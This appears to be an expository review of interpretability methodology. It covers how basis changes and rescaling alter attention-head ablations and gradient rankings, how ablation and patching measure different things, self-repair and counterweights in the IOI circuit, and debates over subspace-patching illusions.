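The keys appear to stretch the first coordinate, while the queries treat both coordinates alike. With G = diag(3, 1), the query matrix becomes diag(3, 1) and the key matrix becomes the identity, so the stretch moves from the keys to the queries. The angles between keys also change. Tokens with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) originally have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.8. After the rewrite, their keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. A researcher would call the keys similar in one version and unrelated in the other, though the head behaves identically in both.

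The choice of basis can also change the result of an ablation. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is a sum of one term per coordinate, and deleting a coordinate removes its term. In the original basis, the terms are

[3 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can measure the size of each by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Deleting coordinate 1 changes the product by 3 and deleting coordinate 2 changes it by 1, so the first coordinate looks three times as important.

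If we instead rotate the original basis by 45 degrees, the matrices become

W_Q = (1/√2) [1 −1; 1 1] and W_K = (1/√2) [3 −3; 1 1]

Their product is still diag(3, 1), but the two terms are now ½[3 1; 3 1] and ½[3 −1; −3 1]. Each has norm √5, or about 2.24, so the coordinates look equally important.

| Change applied to the original basis | Effect of deleting coordinate 1 | Effect of deleting coordinate 2 |
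| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 1 |
| G = diag(3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| G = [1 −4; 0 1] | 5 | 4.12 |

In the last row, deleting one coordinate changes the product by more than the norm of the whole product, which is 3.16. The two terms are large but mostly cancel, so deleting one leaves the other uncancelled. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that the change from deleting a coordinate has no upper limit and that its smallest possible value is the product's smallest nonzero singular value, which is 1 here. Kim also proves that the coordinates keep their separate contributions only if G does nothing beyond rescaling and reordering them, which explains why the second row matches the first.

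The ablated heads also compute different functions, even though the intact heads compute the same one. In the original basis, a query from a token (1, 0) gives a score of 0 to a token (0, 1), and deleting coordinate 2 leaves that score at 0. In the rotated basis, deleting coordinate 2 raises the score to 0.5.

Ablating the head's whole output avoids this problem. The output depends on the weights only through W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, so ablating it has the same effect in every basis. Ablating a single ReLU neuron is also safe, because the layer's symmetries only reorder and rescale neurons. In a head with rotary encoding, ablating a whole rotating pair is unambiguous, but ablating one coordinate of the pair is not, because the 45-degree rotation is still allowed.

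### Ranking heads by their gradients

Ablating every component of a large model takes many runs, so researchers often estimate each component's importance from gradients. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all weights. Some pruning methods, which remove parts of a model to make it smaller, keep the components with the largest gradients. Kim tested whether the ranking of components by gradient stays the same when the weights are written in a different form.

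Suppose a head's queries are multiplied by c and its keys divided by c. A nudge of fixed size is now smaller in proportion to the query weights, so the query gradient shrinks by a factor of c, while the key gradient grows by the same factor. If a and b are the squared norms of the original query and key gradients, the head's combined score S satisfies

S(c)² = a/c² + b·c²

The smallest possible value of S² is 2√(ab), and S² grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. If one head has a = b = 9 and another has a = b = 1, their squared scores are 18 and 2. Multiplying the second head's queries by 5 and dividing its keys by 5 raises its squared score to about 25, which ranks it above the first head.

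Kim generalises this by proving that if every head has nonzero query and key gradients and can be rescaled independently, rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads without changing the network's function. The proof works by choosing a score above every head's minimum, then rescaling the heads so that their scores lie above it in the desired order. Kim applied this method to a trained DistilBERT model and exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in a layer. No prediction changed, and no output score changed by as much as 0.00001.

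To audit a gradient-based method, Kim first makes two versions of a trained model that should be equivalent. Kim then runs both to confirm that their outputs match to within rounding error, since otherwise any later difference might come from a real change in the model. After this check, Kim compares the two versions' gradient rankings and the decisions based on them. Finally, Kim repeats the comparison with a proposed remedy.

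In 66 audits of attention layers in language classifiers, with rescaling factors from 0.125 to 10, the two versions typically shared only one of the three heads ranked most important, a median overlap of 1/3. That is only slightly better than chance, since these layers have 12 heads and two random choices of three would overlap by 1/4 on average. Kim found the same median in an image classifier and in two sizes of GPT-2. Rescaling also affected privacy-preserving training, which caps the size of each example's gradient. For a median of 20.8% of examples, rescaling changed whether the gradient exceeded the cap.

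The most striking case was an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews with 95.18% accuracy. Kim ranked all the heads by gradient in the original model and in a rescaled version, then removed the lowest 15%, or 22 heads, from each. The two rankings differed on four of the heads to remove. After pruning, the original version scored 50.92%, close to guessing, while the rescaled version scored 94.84%. The version that failed was the one that training had produced, so rescaling did not spoil a good ranking. There was no particular reason to consider either ranking the right one, and one of them happened to place heads that the model needed in the lowest 15%.

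### Repairing the rankings

Kim tested several remedies. One measures a head's importance by ablating its output and recording how much the model's outputs change. Another multiplies the norm of a block of weights by the norm of its gradient, so that the factors c and 1/c cancel. A third, canonical balancing, rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing the gradients. All three gave identical top-three heads in all 66 audits. Canonical balancing also gave identical pruning decisions in all 14 tests that ranked heads across a whole model.

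The second and third remedies deal with rescaling but not with changes that mix coordinates. For those changes, Kim uses the gradient of the whole product to derive a score that stays the same under any invertible G. This score can't rank individual coordinates, since they have no fixed identity. Kim also notes that the heads on which two balanced versions agree may still be the wrong ones to remove.

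It's less clear how often this problem affects rankings in practice. Kim describes the widest rescaling as a stress test. Across eight public models, balancing the paired matrices would take factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. With milder factors of 0.5 to 2, still a wider range than the natural imbalance, the average overlap in DistilBERT's top three heads was 0.787. The experiments show that a model's function does not determine its gradient ranking, but not that most published rankings are wrong.

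On a paraphrase-detection task, mild rescaling led to pruned models whose accuracies differed by 17.89 percentage points, although on the sentiment task the gap was below one point. Some compression tools deliberately rescale paired weights before storing them at lower precision, so a researcher who downloads a compressed model may get a different ranking from one who uses the original.

### What a rewrite can and cannot change

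Yao and colleagues propose a general rule that if rewriting the weights changes a quantity but preserves the function they compute, the quantity is a property of those particular weights and not of the function. Applying this rule to common measurements gives these results.

| Measurement | Can a rewrite change it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention scores | No | They depend on W_Q W_Kᵀ |
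| Effect of ablating a whole head | No | The head's output is the same in every basis |
| Effect of ablating one query-key coordinate | Yes | A rewrite can mix coordinates |
| Cosine similarity between two keys | Yes | A rewrite can stretch some directions more than others |
| Norm of a weight matrix or its gradient | Yes | Paired matrices can trade scale |
| Gradient with respect to the input | No | It depends only on the function |
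| Directions in the residual stream that the queries can read | No | G mixes the columns of W_Q but not the space they span |

Changing the basis inside a head has no effect on the residual stream, so it doesn't cast doubt on angles between directions there. Angles measured inside the head do depend on the basis, even with rotary encoding, because a researcher can still stretch some pairs of coordinates more than others.

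Yao and colleagues apply the rule to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that are similar to others in the same head. They don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to explaining its success by the cosine similarity of the keys, since two equivalent versions of a model could discard different tokens. They suggest comparing keys by how much the attention scores would change, on average over the queries that actually occur, if one key replaced the other. This measure is the same in every equivalent version. Because it also depends on recorded activations, it is closer to evidence of use than cosine similarity is.

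Yao and colleagues accept that training produces a single set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about the model we have. A researcher can report the angle between two keys in a particular model, but has to show that the result is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. Such regularities may well exist, since the mild imbalance in Kim's public models suggests that training doesn't choose at random among equivalent weights.

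A quantity that stays the same when the weights are rewritten in an equivalent form is not an artefact of notation, but it may still be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. For example, a head's product W_Q W_Kᵀ might give a very high score to a pair of tokens that never occur in the same text.

### Predicting a head's role from an invariant

If the products are what matter, researchers might learn something about a head by measuring them. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tried this for models with rotary encoding. The paper defines a number ρ for each head, which compares the part of the query-key product that varies with distance to the part that does not:

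ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Q (R(Δ) − I) W_Kᵀ‖² / ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖²

Here Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. If ρ is zero, the head's scores can't depend on relative position at any of these distances, whatever the input. Changing the basis inside the head doesn't affect ρ, and computing ρ doesn't require running the model.

Bento compared ρ with a test for induction heads. The test measured each head's behaviour on repeated random sequences. Induction heads help the model continue repeated patterns, for example by predicting "B" after a later "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Bento expected these heads to have low ρ because they attend to matching content wherever it occurred.

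| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The relationship is strong for a single number computed from weights, and it appears in all four models. It is more useful for ruling heads out than for identifying them. The lowest 7% of TinyLlama's 704 heads by ρ contains about 49 heads, and only ten of those are the strongest induction heads. Bento states that ρ measures capacity, not usage, and that low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. "Necessary" is a strong claim to base on four models, particularly when one of them spreads its ten strongest induction heads over nearly a third of the range.

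There is also a symmetry that ρ does not account for. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its softmax proportions unchanged. W_Q W_Kᵀ can have a component that does only this, for example if every token's vector shares a common part. This component affects ρ but not the head's behaviour. Bento argues that training usually discourages such components because it penalises large weights.

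Bento also used ρ to choose where to intervene. YaRN adjusts rotary encoding so that a model can handle longer texts, but it can worsen predictions on texts of ordinary length. Applying it to every head of Mistral-7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.63 to 19.37 on short texts. Applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. This is weak evidence that ρ picked out the right heads, because Bento did not compare them with a random half, and changing fewer heads might do less damage whichever heads they are.

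### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too vague to test. They propose defining it by four symmetries, which concern the relation between a model and its user, unlike the weight symmetries discussed so far.

The first symmetry requires that the user can predict what the model will do. Translating an input into the user's terms and predicting the answer should give the same result as running the model and translating its output. Checking this for every input is usually impossible, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. The second symmetry therefore requires the model to compress its input into a smaller set of variables without losing anything relevant to the task. The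 third requires these variables to match the user's concepts, so that the model applies "red" to the things a person would call red. The fourth requires the model to have a form the user can reason about, such as a linear formula or a short rule.

Joshi and colleagues agree that explanations should not depend on an arbitrary choice of description. They see symmetry as a complement to identifiability, which concerns whether the evidence and assumptions single out one explanation or only a class of indistinguishable ones. But they object that the proposal doesn't explain how breaking one of the symmetries causes a concrete failure in an existing interpretability method. They also say it risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only for structure that fits human concepts and overlook structure that affects the model's behaviour but has no familiar name.

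Kim's audit provides the kind of link needed to meet the first objection, because it connects a violated symmetry to a pruned model that fails. But it covers symmetries of the weights, not the four in the proposal. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the proposal, reduces the list to three symmetries and turns each into a constraint that researchers can measure or build into a model. Language models built this way performed as well as comparable opaque ones.

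The first symmetry is too weak by itself for claims about mechanisms. Someone who knows that the gated network returns x1·x2 can predict its output on all the data without knowing whether route A or route B produces it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a model's outputs is not the same as understanding its internal behaviour.

The streetlight objection is harder to answer. One constraint in *The Standard Interpretable Model* requires that fixing the values of the user's concepts fixes the output. If a network relies on a variable for which the user has no concept, the output will still vary, violating the constraint. Researchers would then know that their concepts had left something out, but they would need other methods to find out what.

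## What does an ablation or a patch show about use?

Weights are evidence about what a network could do. To find out what it does on particular inputs, researchers use ablation and patching, which replace an activation with another value. The result depends on which value they choose.

### What the replacement value measures

Let Y(x) be a measure of the output on prompt x, usually the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Let A(x) be the activation of the component under study, and let Y(x; A = v) be the value of Y when a researcher sets that activation to v. For patching, x is the clean prompt and x′ is the corrupted one. Researchers usually average these quantities over a set of prompts.

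| Intervention | Quantity | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Y(x) − Y(x; A = 0) | Does the output depend on the component contributing anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | Y(x) − Y(x; A = average of A) | Does it depend on how the activation differs from its average? |
| Resample ablation | Y(x) − Y(x; A = A(x″)), with x″ drawn at random | Does it depend on the activation coming from this prompt rather than another? |
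| Noising | Y(x) − Y(x; A = A(x′)) | Is the clean activation necessary to maintain the behaviour? |
| Denoising | Y(x′; A = A(x)) − Y(x′) | Is the clean activation sufficient to restore the behaviour? |

Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the margin. The activation is 11 on one prompt, 9 on its partner and 10 on average. On the first prompt, zero ablation lowers the margin by 11, mean ablation by 1, and patching from the partner by 2. All three numbers are correct, but zero ablation mostly measures a contribution that the component makes on both prompts, while mean ablation and patching measure only how its activation on the first prompt differs from the average and from the partner.

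Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this for networks in which the components' contributions to a score add up. Patching a component measures the difference between its values on the two prompts, while deleting it measures its value on one of them, and neither number limits the other.

A replacement value can also do damage of its own. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, which removes the information a component carried about the prompt, from spoofing. In spoofing, the new value distorts what later layers compute, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never arose in training.

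To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that harms the model's predictions least. A random replacement chosen independently of the prompt can't do less harm on average, because it is a mixture of constants that each do at least as much harm as the best one. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), which uses prompts like the one about John, Mary and the milk. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the values they inserted rather than the information they removed.

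Replacing a component's activation with the best constant can't detect a constant contribution. If the component always has the same activation, the best constant is that activation, and the component scores zero however much the output depends on it. To detect the contribution, a researcher has to remove it.

### Twelve neurons that barely vary

Researchers often support a claim about a mechanism by showing that removing a chosen group of neurons changes the model's answer, while removing random neurons has little effect. In an example published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 chosen neurons changes its answer to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigates how much such a demonstration establishes, using other neurons in smaller models.

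The first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons from two layers, six for their measured effect when zeroed and six for their effect as estimated from gradients. Every intervention changed activations only at the last token of the prompt.

Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed almost nothing. The effects were additive, with the sum of the single-neuron effects accounting for about 99% of the variation across all subsets of the group. The subsets that mattered most for the original questions also mattered most for reworded versions, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, and zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

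Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% or less. The activations were nearly the same for every question. A neuron's activation typically differed from its average on the other questions by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal, and there was no evidence that the neurons carried information specific to Paris.

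The answer depends on these neurons, since the margin shrinks without their usual signal. But they don't appear to carry the answer to the question, and none of the earlier checks could have revealed this. A signal that is the same for every question should transfer to new ones.

### Why necessity and sufficiency tests disagree

The capital questions produced a large ablation effect and almost no patching effect. Khemais constructs the opposite case, in which patching changes the answer and ablation does not. Two components each contribute 1 to a score on prompt P and −½ on prompt Q, and the network answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. The totals are 2 for P and −1 for Q. Copying either component from P into the run on Q raises the total to ½, so the answer flips to "A". Deleting either component instead raises the total only to −½, so the answer stays "B".

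Copying one component from Q into the run on P doesn't flip the answer either. It lowers the total score from 2 to 0.5, which still gives "A". So each component is sufficient to produce "A" on Q, but neither is necessary for "A" on P. The patch moves the score by 1.5 in both directions. The two tests disagree only because they convert the score into a yes-or-no result, and P starts further from the threshold than Q. Reporting the scores would remove the apparent conflict.

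A component's position in the network can also make the tests disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour, because the neuron's clean activation includes the results of the earlier steps. A component that is sufficient by this test may be only the last step of the mechanism.

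### How much of a group is needed?

In Yavuz's second study, the alternative answer was meaningful. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models answered nearly all the single steps correctly but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 chains. Excluding cases with a very small margin left 11 chains each for Qwen and Llama and 10 for Gemma.

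For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied their activations from the first-step question, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", into the run on the full question. The model then began its answer with the intermediate name, or bridge, in 9 of 11 chains for Qwen, 9 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. The patch typically raised the logit of the bridge ("Simba" in this example) by 4.1 and lowered the logit of the correct answer ("Scar") by 3.7.

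Part of this effect was general disruption. When Yavuz patched in values from a different chain's full question, unrelated to the bridge, the median fall in the margin was 85% for Qwen, 92% for Llama and 85% for Gemma. These estimates are rough, and the interval for Qwen runs from 2% to 140%. A fall of more than 100% means that the model now scores the bridge higher. There was also evidence that the neurons were specific to their chain. When Yavuz patched the same neurons on other chains, using activations from those chains' own first-step questions, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%, compared with more than 150% on the chain for which Yavuz had selected them.

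A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. In 28 chains across the three models, patching the full group made the model prefer the bridge. The smallest subset with the same effect had one to eight neurons, and four or fewer in 21 of the chains. In 17 of the 28, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that each reversed the preference, so no single neuron in the group was necessary for the reversal.

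Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, appearing in 13 of the 15 chains with an original margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This is partly expected, because a small margin takes less to reverse. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new data.

The experiments were small, with at most 11 chains per model and no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz drew only one random group for each question. Yavuz also searched for the smallest subsets among only 12 preselected neurons. The selection favoured neurons with individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination. Finally, Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin, without checking what text the model would generate.

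### The interaction inside a patching effect

Noising and denoising can disagree even when researchers compare scores instead of answers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the size of the disagreement. Let Y(r, s) be the margin when the network runs on prompt r but takes one component's activation from prompt s. With c for the clean prompt and k for the corrupted one, the two effects are

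noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

denoising effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

interaction = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k) − Y(k, c) + Y(k, k)

The interaction is how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. Most patching studies use noising, so the indirect effect they report for a component is its denoising effect plus this interaction. The reported effect therefore depends on the state of the other components as well as on the component itself.

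If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero. Suppose a component and the rest of the network each contribute 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the margin is the sum of the contributions, the four runs give 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the margin is the square of the sum, the runs give 4, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 2. The component then adds 3 to the margin when the rest of the network is clean, but only 1 when the rest is corrupted.

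More generally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the interaction. The limit is the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the signals that bypass the component, and how sharply curved the later layers' response is. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are very similar. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI prompts where the corrupted version used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

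Noising and denoising rank individual heads in the IOI circuit differently. Head 9 in layer 9 (L9H9) copies the correct name to the output. Its denoising effect is 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, but its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. Denoising instead understates nine heads that help detect the repeated name. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising, because restoring such a head does little while the heads it works with still have corrupted values.

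Groups of components interact too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the published IOI circuit, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the margin while the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 once the circuit is noised, a reversal that single-head scores could not have predicted.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, where they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input tested. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interactions in trained networks.

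### When other components compensate

Noising can also understate a component's role because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three main heads that copy the name lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups caused the recovery, they ablated the main heads while holding the backups at their intact-model outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

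They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no score computed from those measurements can tell the two apart. Their method ablates each head once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the figure fell to 40%, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that matter in any damaged network.

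The user must specify the main heads before applying the method, and the evidence for it is weaker beyond the known IOI backups. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair the head did.

Some self-repair may be rescaling. Removing a component can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation before later layers then enlarges what remains. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original values, the backup components still showed about 80% of their growth.

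Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different account, in which nothing switches on. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false. In each, they set one or two main neurons to a range of values and expressed each value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its partner with the opposite truth value, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original. A dose of 1 gives the normal activation, and a dose of −1 gives the partner's. For the component with activations of 11 and 9, m is 10 and Δ is −2, so zero ablation is a dose of −10, far outside the two prompts' range of −1 to 1.

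Between doses of −1 and 1, a later component's contribution E was close to a linear function of the dose λ, E = own + γλ, where "own" and γ are constants for that component (apart from a small difference between true and false statements). If γ is negative, the component opposes the main neuron's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 at the normal dose of 1, 1 at a dose of zero and 3 at a dose of −1. It follows the same rule at all three doses, even though the increase looks like a backup switching on.

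Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. But they ran the main experiments on one task at one token position, and they had selected components that promote or suppress words about truth. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at ½ and −½, which makes a sudden switch unlikely but doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

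Heads labelled as backups may not all work the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that L11H2 lowered the IOI margin by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 after they ablated the main heads, which is how a counterweight might behave. L10H2's effect went from 0.05 to 0.31, which looks more like a nearly dormant backup. Three other heads had about the same effect with or without the main heads. Whichever account is right for a given head, a small effect from a single ablation is poor evidence that the component does little.

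### What a controlled intervention establishes

A well-controlled intervention shows that a particular measure of the output depends on a component, for a stated replacement and a stated set of inputs. Changing only the corrupted prompts can change the conclusion. L5H5, one of the heads that help detect a repeated name, ranks second by noising when the corrupted IOI prompts use three unrelated names, but falls outside the top 26 when they only swap the two names. The choice of measure also matters. After one of Yavuz's patches, Qwen answered "Liverpool, England" to a question whose correct answer was England. Yavuz counted first words and so recorded this as a change to the bridge, although the response still included the correct answer.

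Researchers often want to use a measured effect to predict what will happen when another part of the circuit also changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally can't justify such predictions, because it never produces the necessary combinations of activations. They tested these combinations for pairs of heads in the IOI circuit. In each pair, they set the output of a name-copying head to chosen values, then checked whether its effect on the margin changed when they also replaced the output of an earlier head.

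In the median run, the effect changed by an average of 2.62% of its typical size across the combinations tested. The largest change within a run was usually much bigger, with a median of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met its two criteria for a small change, but a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

This small change is compatible with the large interaction for L9H9, because an effect can be stable under one change elsewhere in the network and unstable under another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared runs in which the entire rest of the network had switched prompts, whereas Kadu and colleagues changed only one earlier head. Kadu and colleagues also fixed the later head's output, so they didn't test whether the earlier head affects that output.

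Showing that a network's output depends on a component also doesn't show what the component does, and a patch may work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In the capital-city study, Yavuz showed that zeroing 12 neurons at the last token lowers Qwen3-0.6B's margin by 27% on ten two-option questions, and that swapping their values between questions has almost no effect. The neurons might help the model answer with a letter, or they might only keep later activations within their usual range. Either signal could be the same in every capital question, so swapping values between those questions can't distinguish these possibilities, but using values from prompts in a different format might.

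## Can a test report a mechanism that the network does not use?

A patch can change a network's output through a pathway that has no effect when the network runs normally. Someone who looks only at the output may then credit the patched component with a role it doesn't play. This mistake is more likely when researchers search for the direction, alignment or set of features that best passes a test, because the search may find something that passes for the wrong reason.

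### A direction that opens its own pathway

Networks spread most concepts over many neurons, so researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activation space instead of the whole activation. Let a and b be the component's activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

new activation = b + [(a − b) · v] v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a patch can mislead. The problem can occur even in a layer with two activations. In this example, a model chooses between "Mary" and "John", and a route outside the layer adds 3 to the margin for "Mary" on prompt A and subtracts 3 on prompt B. The layer itself adds three times its second activation to the margin, while its first activation affects nothing downstream. The activations are (2, 0) on A and (−2, 0) on B.

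The first activation differs between the prompts but is causally disconnected. The second could affect the answer but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between the prompts. The layer therefore contributes nothing on either prompt.

The vector v = (1, 1)/√2 combines the two. The difference a − b is (4, 0), and its dot product with v is 4/√2. Multiplying that by v gives (2, 2), so the new activation is (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2). The layer now adds 6, and the margin rises from −3 to 3, its value on prompt A.

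| Patch from A into B | New activation | Margin for "Mary" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (−2, 0) | −3 |
| First activation only | (2, 0) | −3 |
| Second activation only | (−2, 0) | −3 |
| Whole layer | (2, 0) | −3 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | 3 |

The disconnected activation determines how large the change is, and the dormant one carries it to the output. Neither could do this alone.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send information about the order of the two names through the residual stream to the name-copying heads in later layers. The information can therefore bypass the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction whose patch changes the output as intended.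 They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

| What they patched | Average fall in the margin | Share of answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

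The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Every direction in the residual stream is connected to at least one later component, so the part removed for that row was the part that three name-copying heads could not read.

This problem can easily arise in MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect downstream. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. They expect such directions to exist in most MLPs between two communicating components.

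The same process may explain why ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing an MLP's output weights, can work in layers where the model doesn't appear to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction, and almost all of the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

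### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called these results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They define an explanation as a simpler model that predicts how the network behaves when someone intervenes on it, and they consider it better when those interventions control the behaviour more reliably. A direction that switches the answer as predicted meets this standard even if part of it is disconnected, which they see as just a fact about the network's geometry.

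Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe what carries the information when nobody intervenes. The patch shows that the layer has the capacity to change the answer, and the dispute is over whether it also shows that the network uses the layer. The patch doesn't show this for the two-activation layer, since ablating the layer changes neither prompt's margin.

One could also describe that layer as carrying the name order twice, with opposite effects that cancel, since patching along (1, −1)/√2 instead of (1, 1)/√2 lowers the margin by 6. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this description for GPT-2, but consider it less likely because the misleading direction appears whatever the MLP's weights are, and because they doubt that strong features often cancel almost exactly.

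Wu and colleagues also challenge the test of removing the disconnected part. They use a toy network from the original paper, with three hidden activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Makelov and colleagues regard h₃ as the direction that genuinely carries x and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusory one. If x is 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 5, patching along either direction gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along h₃ without its disconnected part gives only 1.8, so the genuine direction also fails this test.

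That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the output is 5. They expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, and here it doesn't. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test still can't separate the two. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, than in the toy network, where the hidden layer carries the entire signal.

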